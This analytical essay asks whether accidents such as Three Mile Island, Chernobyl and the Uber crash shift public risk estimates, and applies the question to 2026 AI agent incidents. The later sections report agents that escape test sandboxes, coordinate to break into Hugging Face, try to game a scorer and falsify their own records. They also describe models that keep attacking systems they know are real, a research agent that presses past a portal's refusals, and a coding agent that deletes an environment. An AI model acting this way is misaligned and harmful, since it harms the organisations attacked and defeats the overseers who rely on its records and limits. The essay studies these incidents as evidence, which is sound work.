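Nuclear power is the best-documented case of an industry telling the public that an accident elsewhere had no bearing on its own reactors. On 28 March 1979, mechanical failures and operators' errors turned a cooling malfunction at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania into a partial meltdown. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time. Around 140,000 people evacuated voluntarily, according to a review of past warning shots in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the meltdown.

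In a 1977 poll by CBS News and the *New York Times*, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants. In April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident, 46% did. The polls were almost two years apart, so other events may explain part of the drop. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, but high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand had already made reactors a poor investment. The United States did not approve another commercial reactor until 2012. On the whole, the case supports Slovic, who used it as an example of an accident that killed nobody but still had enormous costs for society.

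On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded. Western operators soon argued that the reactor was fundamentally different from theirs. Walter Marshall, chairman of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, was among the most prominent. The argument had a sound technical basis. In most Western reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. At Chernobyl, graphite slowed the neutrons and the water mainly absorbed them, so at low power the reaction grew stronger as the water boiled. The reactor also lacked a containment building like the one that held most of the radioactive material at Three Mile Island.

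The public does not seem to have drawn the same distinction between reactor designs. In a CBS and *Times* poll taken after the accident in 1986, 34% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants, 12 points fewer than in 1979. Because those polls were seven years apart, the whole fall can't be attributed to Chernobyl. Fukushima provides a rough comparison, since the reactors that melted down there in 2011 were of an American design and American operators couldn't call them foreign technology. Approval in the same series fell 14 points, from 57% in 2008 to 43% just after Fukushima. If the difference in design had reassured many people in 1986, approval would probably have fallen much less then.

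After the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted by large majorities in referendums in November 1987 to repeal laws that supported nuclear power. By 1990 Italy had closed its last reactors, none of which was of the Chernobyl type. Neighbouring France, which also received fallout from the accident, kept building reactors.

American regulators paid more attention to the design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded in a 1989 assessment that Chernobyl did not require immediate changes to its rules for commercial plants. But the United States had one large reactor with some of the same features. The N Reactor at Hanford, Washington, used graphite and cooling water and had no full containment building. The Department of Energy shut it down in January 1987 for safety improvements and never restarted it. Engineers reacted more strongly where the cause of the accident was shared, as they would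 if they weighed the evidence by likelihood ratios.

One cause of the Chernobyl accident, a poor safety culture, could arise with any kind of reactor. The international experts who reviewed the accident for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" for the habits and priorities that make an organisation take hazards seriously. Their revised report of 1992 put more weight on the reactor's design and less on the operators' mistakes than their first report had, but it also criticised safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. Western utilities could truthfully say that their reactors would not behave like the one at Chernobyl, but their staff might still ignore warnings. Similarly, the operators in the invented 6,000-megawatt case let the shedding continue out of habit, and people overseeing a frontier AI agent could make the same mistake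 even if a load forecaster is "not real AI".

An accident in one technology can also affect how people think about a related, more dangerous one. On 14 May 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev spoke about Chernobyl on Soviet television, linked it to the danger of nuclear war and extended a moratorium on weapons tests. Twenty years later he wrote that the accident had made it much easier to imagine what a nuclear bomb would do. Going from reactors to bombs is more like going from grid software to frontier agents than comparing two kinds of reactor is. But this is weak evidence, because Gorbachev had begun the moratorium in 1985 and already wanted arms control. The physical harm was also similar in kind, since a reactor accident and a bomb both spread radioactive material, whereas a load forecaster's error doesn't resemble an agent's deception in that way.

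Governments responded differently to the two accidents. The Option Space lists five conditions that seem to make an international agreement more likely after a crisis:

- an existing institution that can bring countries together and draft a treaty
- clear evidence of the cause
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- solutions that are ready to use

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad and revealed gaps that American regulators could close themselves. It led to better operator training and a new industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but no treaty. Chernobyl's fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany, and workers at a Swedish plant detected it before Moscow admitted the accident. Both Cold War blocs already trusted the IAEA, and governments concluded two binding conventions within five months, one on early notification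 and one on assistance. Plant operators then formed a world association modelled on the institute the Americans had set up after Three Mile Island.

The ozone layer is a counterexample to Gwern's objection. Chemists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying ozone, and industry resisted regulation for ten years. Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. There were no casualties and no dramatic event, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The Option Space says this worked because a United Nations body had done preparatory work and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell. The evidence was also a measurement that other scientists could repeat, which made it harder to dismiss than a chatbot's threat.

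The Option Space warns that its conditions overlap and are not a predictive model. With only a handful of well-known cases, almost any list of five conditions could be made to fit. Even so, a regional blackout inside one country would look much more like Three Mile Island than like Chernobyl, and would likely lead to new rules for utilities, probably about the fault that had just occurred. In *Each unique, and each was supposed to be impossible…*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an anthropologist makes this point about the reactor accidents at Windscale, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Engineers learned from each accident how to improve their designs, but the next accident happened in a different way.

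### The Uber crash

The fatal Uber crash of 2018 is more relevant because the system that failed was a machine-learning system. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, so she was then roughly 110 metres away, several times the distance it needed to stop.

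The car lost most of that time because its software discarded the record of her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software detected that a collision was unavoidable, 1.2 seconds remained, and Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to prevent needless braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking system. The safety driver, who should have intervened, had been looking at her phone.

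The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and inadequate safety culture as contributing factors, as well as the pedestrian's conduct and Arizona's lax oversight. The perception software's errors appear throughout the NTSB's account of the crash but not in its formal statement of probable cause. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

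AAA, the American motoring association, asked drivers in late 2017 and again in April 2018, within a month of the crash, whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The share who said yes rose from 63% to 73%. Each survey included about 1,000 adults, so the 10-point rise is probably more than sampling error. The question was about all self-driving vehicles, so concern spread from one company's car to the whole sector.

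The rise was not unusually large for this series. The figure had fallen from 78% in early 2017 to 63% by the end of that year without any comparable good news. A second death also occurred before the April survey. On 23 March 2018 a Tesla with its driver-assistance system switched on crashed in California and killed its driver, so people may have been reacting to either death or both. By early 2019 the figure was 71%.

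Companies and officials mostly treated the crash as Uber's problem. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state but let Waymo, its main competitor there, continue. Toyota and Nvidia did pause their own tests, but John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said within a week that he was confident his company's technology would have handled the situation. His claim was the Chernobyl argument applied within one industry. Regulators did not stop Waymo from starting a paid taxi service near Phoenix that December.

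It is much harder to tell whether the crash changed views of AI in general. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018 and found that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. They had not asked the question before the crash, so the survey cannot show whether views changed, though the figures are at least inconsistent with a collapse in support.

A later accident suggests that a failure does not always change views even of its own sector. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car struck her, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the state believed Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.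 Although Cruise suffered far more than Uber had, fear of the technology did not rise. In AAA's surveys, 68% of drivers were afraid of self-driving vehicles in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024.

### Forecasting errors during the lockdowns

The machine-learning failure that most resembles Gartner's example happened in many countries at once and attracted very little attention. In spring 2020, lockdowns closed offices and factories, and the International Energy Agency reported that electricity demand fell by 20% or more in several countries under full lockdown. The usual inputs to demand-forecasting models did not show that people had been told to stay at home. In the worst case, a model would still have forecast 40,000 megawatts for an ordinary Tuesday when actual demand was 20% lower, at 32,000 megawatts, making the forecast a quarter too high. Operators could limit such errors because they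 could see demand falling and correct the forecasts by hand.

David Obst, Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude reported in a 2021 paper on France that models trained on historical data had performed poorly since the start of the pandemic. They proposed models that adjust continuously to the latest data, and improved the French forecasts by using what had been learned from the earlier lockdown in Italy. It was sound to use one system's failure to predict another's because both failed for the same reason.

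A prepared grid can absorb a large error in a human forecast, as India's did during the country's lockdown. Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked households to switch off their lights for nine minutes on the evening of 5 April 2020. Grid engineers expected demand to fall by 12,000 to 14,000 megawatts, but it fell by more than 30,000. The grid stayed up, and the engineers had kept hydroelectric plants ready to change output quickly.

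The forecasting errors caused no blackout, so the public didn't notice them, and concern stayed with the specialists who had to fix them. The errors were still better evidence about learned systems than many accidents are, because they showed that models built by different people in different countries could fail in the same week because conditions had changed. But distribution shift was already well known, so even a reader who followed the episode closely had little reason to change their estimate of frontier agent risk. The public had no chance to overreact to the errors or dismiss them, since people do either only after a failure interrupts something they use.

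### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions across the city, some blocking traffic, and Waymo suspended its service until the next day. In this case a power failure interrupted an AI system, the reverse of Gartner's scenario, but transport was still disrupted, and many videos showed it.

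Waymo said a few days later that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had passed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for a response. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

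This was a failure of the safeguard more than of the driving software. People can confirm requests that arrive separately, but they can't keep up when one event makes every car send a request at the same time. The same could happen to a utility that relied on a small control room to approve the actions of many automated systems, or to a company that ran thousands of AI agents and expected its staff to approve their riskier actions. The failure is evidence about how well people would supervise agents, not about how the agents would behave.

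Public discussion was mostly about Waymo and robotaxis in emergencies. State regulators said they were looking into the stoppages, and a member of the city's Board of Supervisors called for a hearing. Elon Musk posted that Tesla's robotaxis had been unaffected. Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers behind the wheel, so the comparison was weak evidence about the software, but it encouraged people to treat the failure as Waymo's alone. Concern spread to robotaxis in general to some extent, but the reactions of officials and competitors show little sign that it spread to AI as a whole. Nobody was badly hurt, and Waymo announced a fix within the week, which is how Gwern expects a warning shot to fade from attention.

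### How investigations divide the blame

The lockdown forecasts did not cut off anyone's power, and a fire caused the San Francisco outage. Official investigators did not blame a machine-learning model for the loss of an essential service in either case. Even if a model did cause such a loss, investigators might assign it a surprisingly small role in their official report.

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows why. It affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and involved two important software problems, neither of which concerned machine learning. At the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, a bug stopped the alarm system without anyone noticing, so operators didn't know that their lines were failing. The regional coordinator used a state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the grid from incomplete measurements. It produced no useful results for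 much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst who had fixed an earlier error forgot to switch its automatic runs back on.

The joint task force that investigated the blackout sorted the causes into four groups: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, its operators' poor awareness of what was happening, its failure to trim trees near power lines, and inadequate support from the regional coordinators. The task force put the bug in the second group. A journalist could accurately have called the event a software failure, a management failure or a tree-trimming failure, and each description would have suggested a different lesson.

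Such lists are useful to engineers, because removing any one cause might have prevented the blackout. They are misleading if readers treat the causes as shares that add up to 100%. In the invented 6,000-megawatt case, customers would have kept their power if the decimal had been in the right place, and would have had it back within moments if the operators had acted. The misplaced decimal and the delay were both necessary for the blackout as it happened, so calling the model half responsible has no clear meaning. A report with six findings could make a necessary cause seem only one sixth responsible.

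The wording of an accident report can lead readers to dismiss a wider risk even when the report contains no errors. Investigators look for failures that somebody can correct, and it is easier to recommend better training or supervision than to explain why a neural network classified a person as a bicycle. Utilities and vendors also have reasons to prefer a local mistake as the explanation. Nuclear fallout could be traced to a particular reactor, but The Option Space expects disputes over whether an AI failure was caused by the model's behaviour, the way a company deployed it or an attacker. It compares this with the argument over the origin of COVID-19, which made international cooperation harder.

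People are likely to blame the wrong cause in the first few days after a failure, before investigators have found anything. Within hours of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, people were blaming a cyberattack or renewable energy. The Spanish government reported in June that the blackout had several causes, including poor voltage control. If a utility had advertised an AI control system shortly before a blackout, many people would probably blame AI just as quickly.

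The delay before an investigation's findings are published affects how much they can change people's views. AAA ran its survey less than a month after the Uber crash, when the public had seen the police video and knew that a self-driving car had killed someone. The NTSB did not publish its conclusions until November 2019, twenty months after the crash. By then Waymo was carrying paying passengers. The NTSB's finding that Uber's software had never allowed for a pedestrian outside a crossing mainly interested people who already worked on such systems.

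## The 2026 incidents involving AI agents as a comparison

In July 2026, frontier agents looked for other routes when operators blocked them, enlisted other systems and tried to falsify the record of what they had done. A load forecaster with a misplaced decimal does none of these things. None of the agent incidents disclosed that year cut off power or water. These incidents should have changed people's views more than a regional blackout would if people judge an AI failure by what the system did, and less if they judge it by the damage.

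### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test asks an agent to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Over several days many of them found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for some of the company's internal systems.

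Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

The behaviour was clearly goal-directed. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness can't be used to break in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but that those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other. When agents couldn't solve a task honestly, they tried to fool the program that would score them. They soon worked out the hidden strings, but wrongly believed that the scorer would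 also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack did not improve their scores, because the scorer checked only the string.

The agents also coordinated. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and some risked ruining their own chances by running experiments whose results would help the group. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. A few agents refused. OpenAI believes this cooperation began as a side effect of training that deliberately let agents work together.

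The evidence of deception is more mixed. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of them as a test. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer, never people. Most of this is not deception if deception means producing false beliefs in people. One agent came closer when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description. A record falsified to fool a program will also mislead any person who reads it later. METR had to check whether agents had tampered with the evidence it was using, and could not rule out tampering too subtle to notice.

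METR's findings have other limits. OpenAI decided which dates and questions were in scope and could redact non-public information, though METR says it mentions every redaction important to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. METR also did not investigate whether the agents would have done more severe harm in other circumstances, the most important question for frontier agent risk.

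Early press coverage made the agents seem more innocent than they were. In July, Fortune (2026) reported in a heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which may well be true. But METR's report, published four weeks later, quotes and paraphrases the reasoning of agents that knew they were hacking. Anyone who formed a view in July and stopped following the story would have missed its most informative part.

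OpenAI blamed both the models and the test setup. It found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it. It also had not applied its usual safeguards to the test. In later trials, adding the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI says its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that staff had also missed several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* says the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the match between what a model pursues and what its developers intend)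 as of security.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", although the company had the most to lose from that label. Gwern had expected people to explain such events away one by one. OpenAI instead said the incident was evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed.

### Anthropic's three organisations

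OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The six runs involved three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

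Anthropic had told the models to break into a fictional target, in a simulation with no internet access. The test machines had internet access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. The models therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise. They were persistent, and one scanned about 9,000 possible targets after failing to reach the intended one. Anthropic describes no coordination between runs and no attempt to hide anything from its staff. One model published disguised malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, but it had persuaded itself that the victims were simulated.

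Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This fairly describes most of what happened, but it fits the oldest model, Opus 4.7, less well. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system it was attacking was real, and recognising this never made it stop. Anthropic explains that the models that carried on assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but it also reports that Opus 4.7 reasoned this way in only two of its four runs.

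The newest of the three models did stop when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison. The warning deserves more weight, because if only one of the three models was going to stop and age made no difference, there would still be a one-in-three chance that it was the newest. The conclusion that newer models are safer is also the inference Bostrom worried about, and METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol already count against it.

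### The Medicare portal

The third case did the least damage but is in one respect the most worrying, because the agent, unlike those in the other two, had not been asked to break into anything. In June, an internal OpenAI agent was asked only to research public spending on medicine. According to documents used in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then retrieved both public and non-public files from a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer.

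Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that, according to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the portal repeatedly refused the agent, which "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent changed its means when blocked, which is goal-directed behaviour in the ordinary sense. Neither the government nor OpenAI has described any coordination or deception. The agent lacked the safeguards of public models, and the portal was an old system that the government has since decided to replace, so poor configuration contributed here too. The portal's age explains why the attempt succeeded, but not why an agent looking up statistics made it.

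OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it found no sign that they had read patient records. The agent mostly saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" but the incident "utterly unacceptable". Both remarks are reasonable, since the first is about the damage and the second is about the conduct. But people who heard only the first would think the incident mattered much less than people who heard only the second.

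### Amazon and the Kiro coding agent

People also dismiss incidents involving AI agents. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage that mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

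Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the outage as extremely limited, affecting one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and said that no customers had asked about it. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

This is true of the permissions, which determined how much damage a bad decision could do, but it leaves out the decision itself. In its statement, Amazon doesn't describe what Kiro did or deny that it deleted anything. If the newspaper's sources are right, both the permissions and the deletion were necessary for the outage, just as both the misplaced decimal and the operators' delay were necessary in the invented grid case. Amazon also called one of them the cause and the other a "coincidence", which is a choice about emphasis. Its remedy went beyond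 access controls, since it began requiring a second engineer to review changes to live systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes that Amazon added this safeguard only after the incidents.

A similar argument followed in March, over outages at Amazon's online shop. According to *Financial Times* reporting summarised by Fortune (2026), an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's own explanation that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool, which had relied on an outdated internal wiki. The OECD's incident monitor, whose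 text is AI-generated, nonetheless classed the outages as AI incidents in *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026).

The Kiro outage is the closest of these cases to Gartner's scenario, since both involve a well-meaning engineer, a bad setting and a service outage. There is no public evidence that Kiro coordinated with other agents or concealed anything. Its developer still denied that AI was to blame, even though Kiro is general-purpose software that can act on its own. A utility could make the same denial about a forecasting model, probably more easily.

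The developers' explanations partly match the features of the incidents. Amazon blamed its users, Anthropic blamed operations more than the models, and OpenAI, whose agents had coordinated and tampered with records, blamed alignment as well as security. But with only three companies and a handful of incidents, this pattern could just as well reflect how each company prefers to talk about its mistakes. OpenAI had also let outside investigators read the transcripts, so it could not have denied an alignment problem for long.

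An agreed scale of severity would leave companies less room to choose how to classify an incident. IST's *Q&A* (2026) is an Institute for Security and Technology interview with the three researchers behind such a scale. One of them, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, says that people often dismiss early signs of lost control in working systems as "glitches". The scale has five levels, and the step from the third to the fourth depends mainly on whether people can still reverse what is happening. The Hugging Face breach has features of both. The agents did real harm and worked on hiding their actions, as at level 4, but OpenAI could still stop the runs, as at level 3. The interview also suggests that loss of control would be gradual and probably wouldn't begin with "a dramatic electrical grid blackout". If so, people who wait for a blackout before worrying about agents would probably miss earlier signs.

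### What changed afterwards

The developers reacted most. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment work. At the end of August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It also began to require monitoring of models' written reasoning in more of its training and testing. In September it cancelled the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review, and the OECD's monitor also records a temporary halt in training (OECD, 2026, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*).

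Some industry leaders went further and asked the whole field to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Major AI companies then signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews of their work.

Australia's response was the most formal. The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and asked whether the agent's actions amounted to a criminal offence. By December the breach had also strengthened the case for AI safety legislation that the government hoped to introduce in 2027. Much of Albanese's anger was about OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after it happened, when it emailed an inbox for tips from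 the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later. The taskforce exists partly because of this delay, so it is not good evidence of what ministers believe about agents.

Donald Trump continued to oppose slowing AI development, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Members of both parties in Congress proposed measures to regulate AI, but none was likely to advance soon because Congress was in recess ahead of the midterm elections. The accord fits Trump's position because it was voluntary and let the companies promise reviews without any new law.

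None of this shows how much anyone changed their estimate of the risk from frontier agents. A company can pause training because it now thinks its models are more dangerous, expects regulation or needs to repair its computers. Trump could have raised his estimate and still thought that losing to China would be worse. A minister who already considered agents dangerous might use a breach to pass a law they had wanted for years, without changing their estimate of the risk.

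### What the polls can show

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed American adults from 24 to 28 September, beginning on the day Australia announced the Medicare breach. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the pace was "about right" and 8% thought it "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. CBS News described its own September poll similarly in *Will AI harm humans?*, whose headline says that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

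These figures show that many people were worried in September, but not that worry had grown since June. If, hypothetically, 58% had said "too fast" in June and each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the six-point rise would exceed the sampling error, which is about four points for a difference between two polls of that size. Even then, the polls would not show that agents had caused the rise. About as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control, and data centres had become an issue in major political races. One truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press was most worried about losing his job to self-driving lorries. When he discussed the risk of losing control of AI, he mentioned the 1984 film *The Terminator*.

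Someone might also answer "too fast" because of jobs, electricity bills or schoolwork while thinking that agents pose no danger at all, so the answer doesn't measure how likely people think severe harm is. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) chose it, so some answers may reflect views of the president's policy. A better test would have been to ask the same people, in June and again in September, how likely they thought AI agents were to cause severe harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Forecasters could have done this more precisely by recording a probability on both dates. Their forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability are not a substitute, because a forecaster can expect capable systems sooner without thinking them any more likely to turn against their users.

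### Rising capability and a wave of disclosures

Even if opinion measurably changed, it would be hard to attribute the change to the incidents, because the models improved during the same months. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards in response to the Hugging Face breach and, "separately", because of the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model. A forecaster who raised their risk estimate in September might have been reacting to the breach or to the improved capabilities. The two are also connected, since a less capable agent could not have carried out the breach.

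The incidents were also much less independent of each other than the headlines suggested. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review that followed it. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April and the Medicare breach from June, so the disclosures from July to September reflect a sudden increase in searching, but not necessarily in misbehaviour. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, as The Decoder noted in July, and anyone who had read about those had less to learn from the new disclosures.

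Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and gives each of the three disclosures a likelihood ratio of 2 (again an invented figure). The estimate should rise to 47% if the disclosures are independent, but only to about 18% if all three mainly reveal the same fact, that persistent agents will break rules when safeguards are off.

Most of what the public knows about these incidents came from the developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, but it took OpenAI to identify the agents responsible. The organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Australia's own systems had missed the Medicare breach. The developers could therefore choose when to speak and which explanation to put first. But they also had the agents' written reasoning, which is how METR could tell what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. Millions of people would notice a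 blackout within seconds, but if a forecasting model had caused it, there would be no reasoning to read, and the utility might not even have kept a record of the model's inputs.
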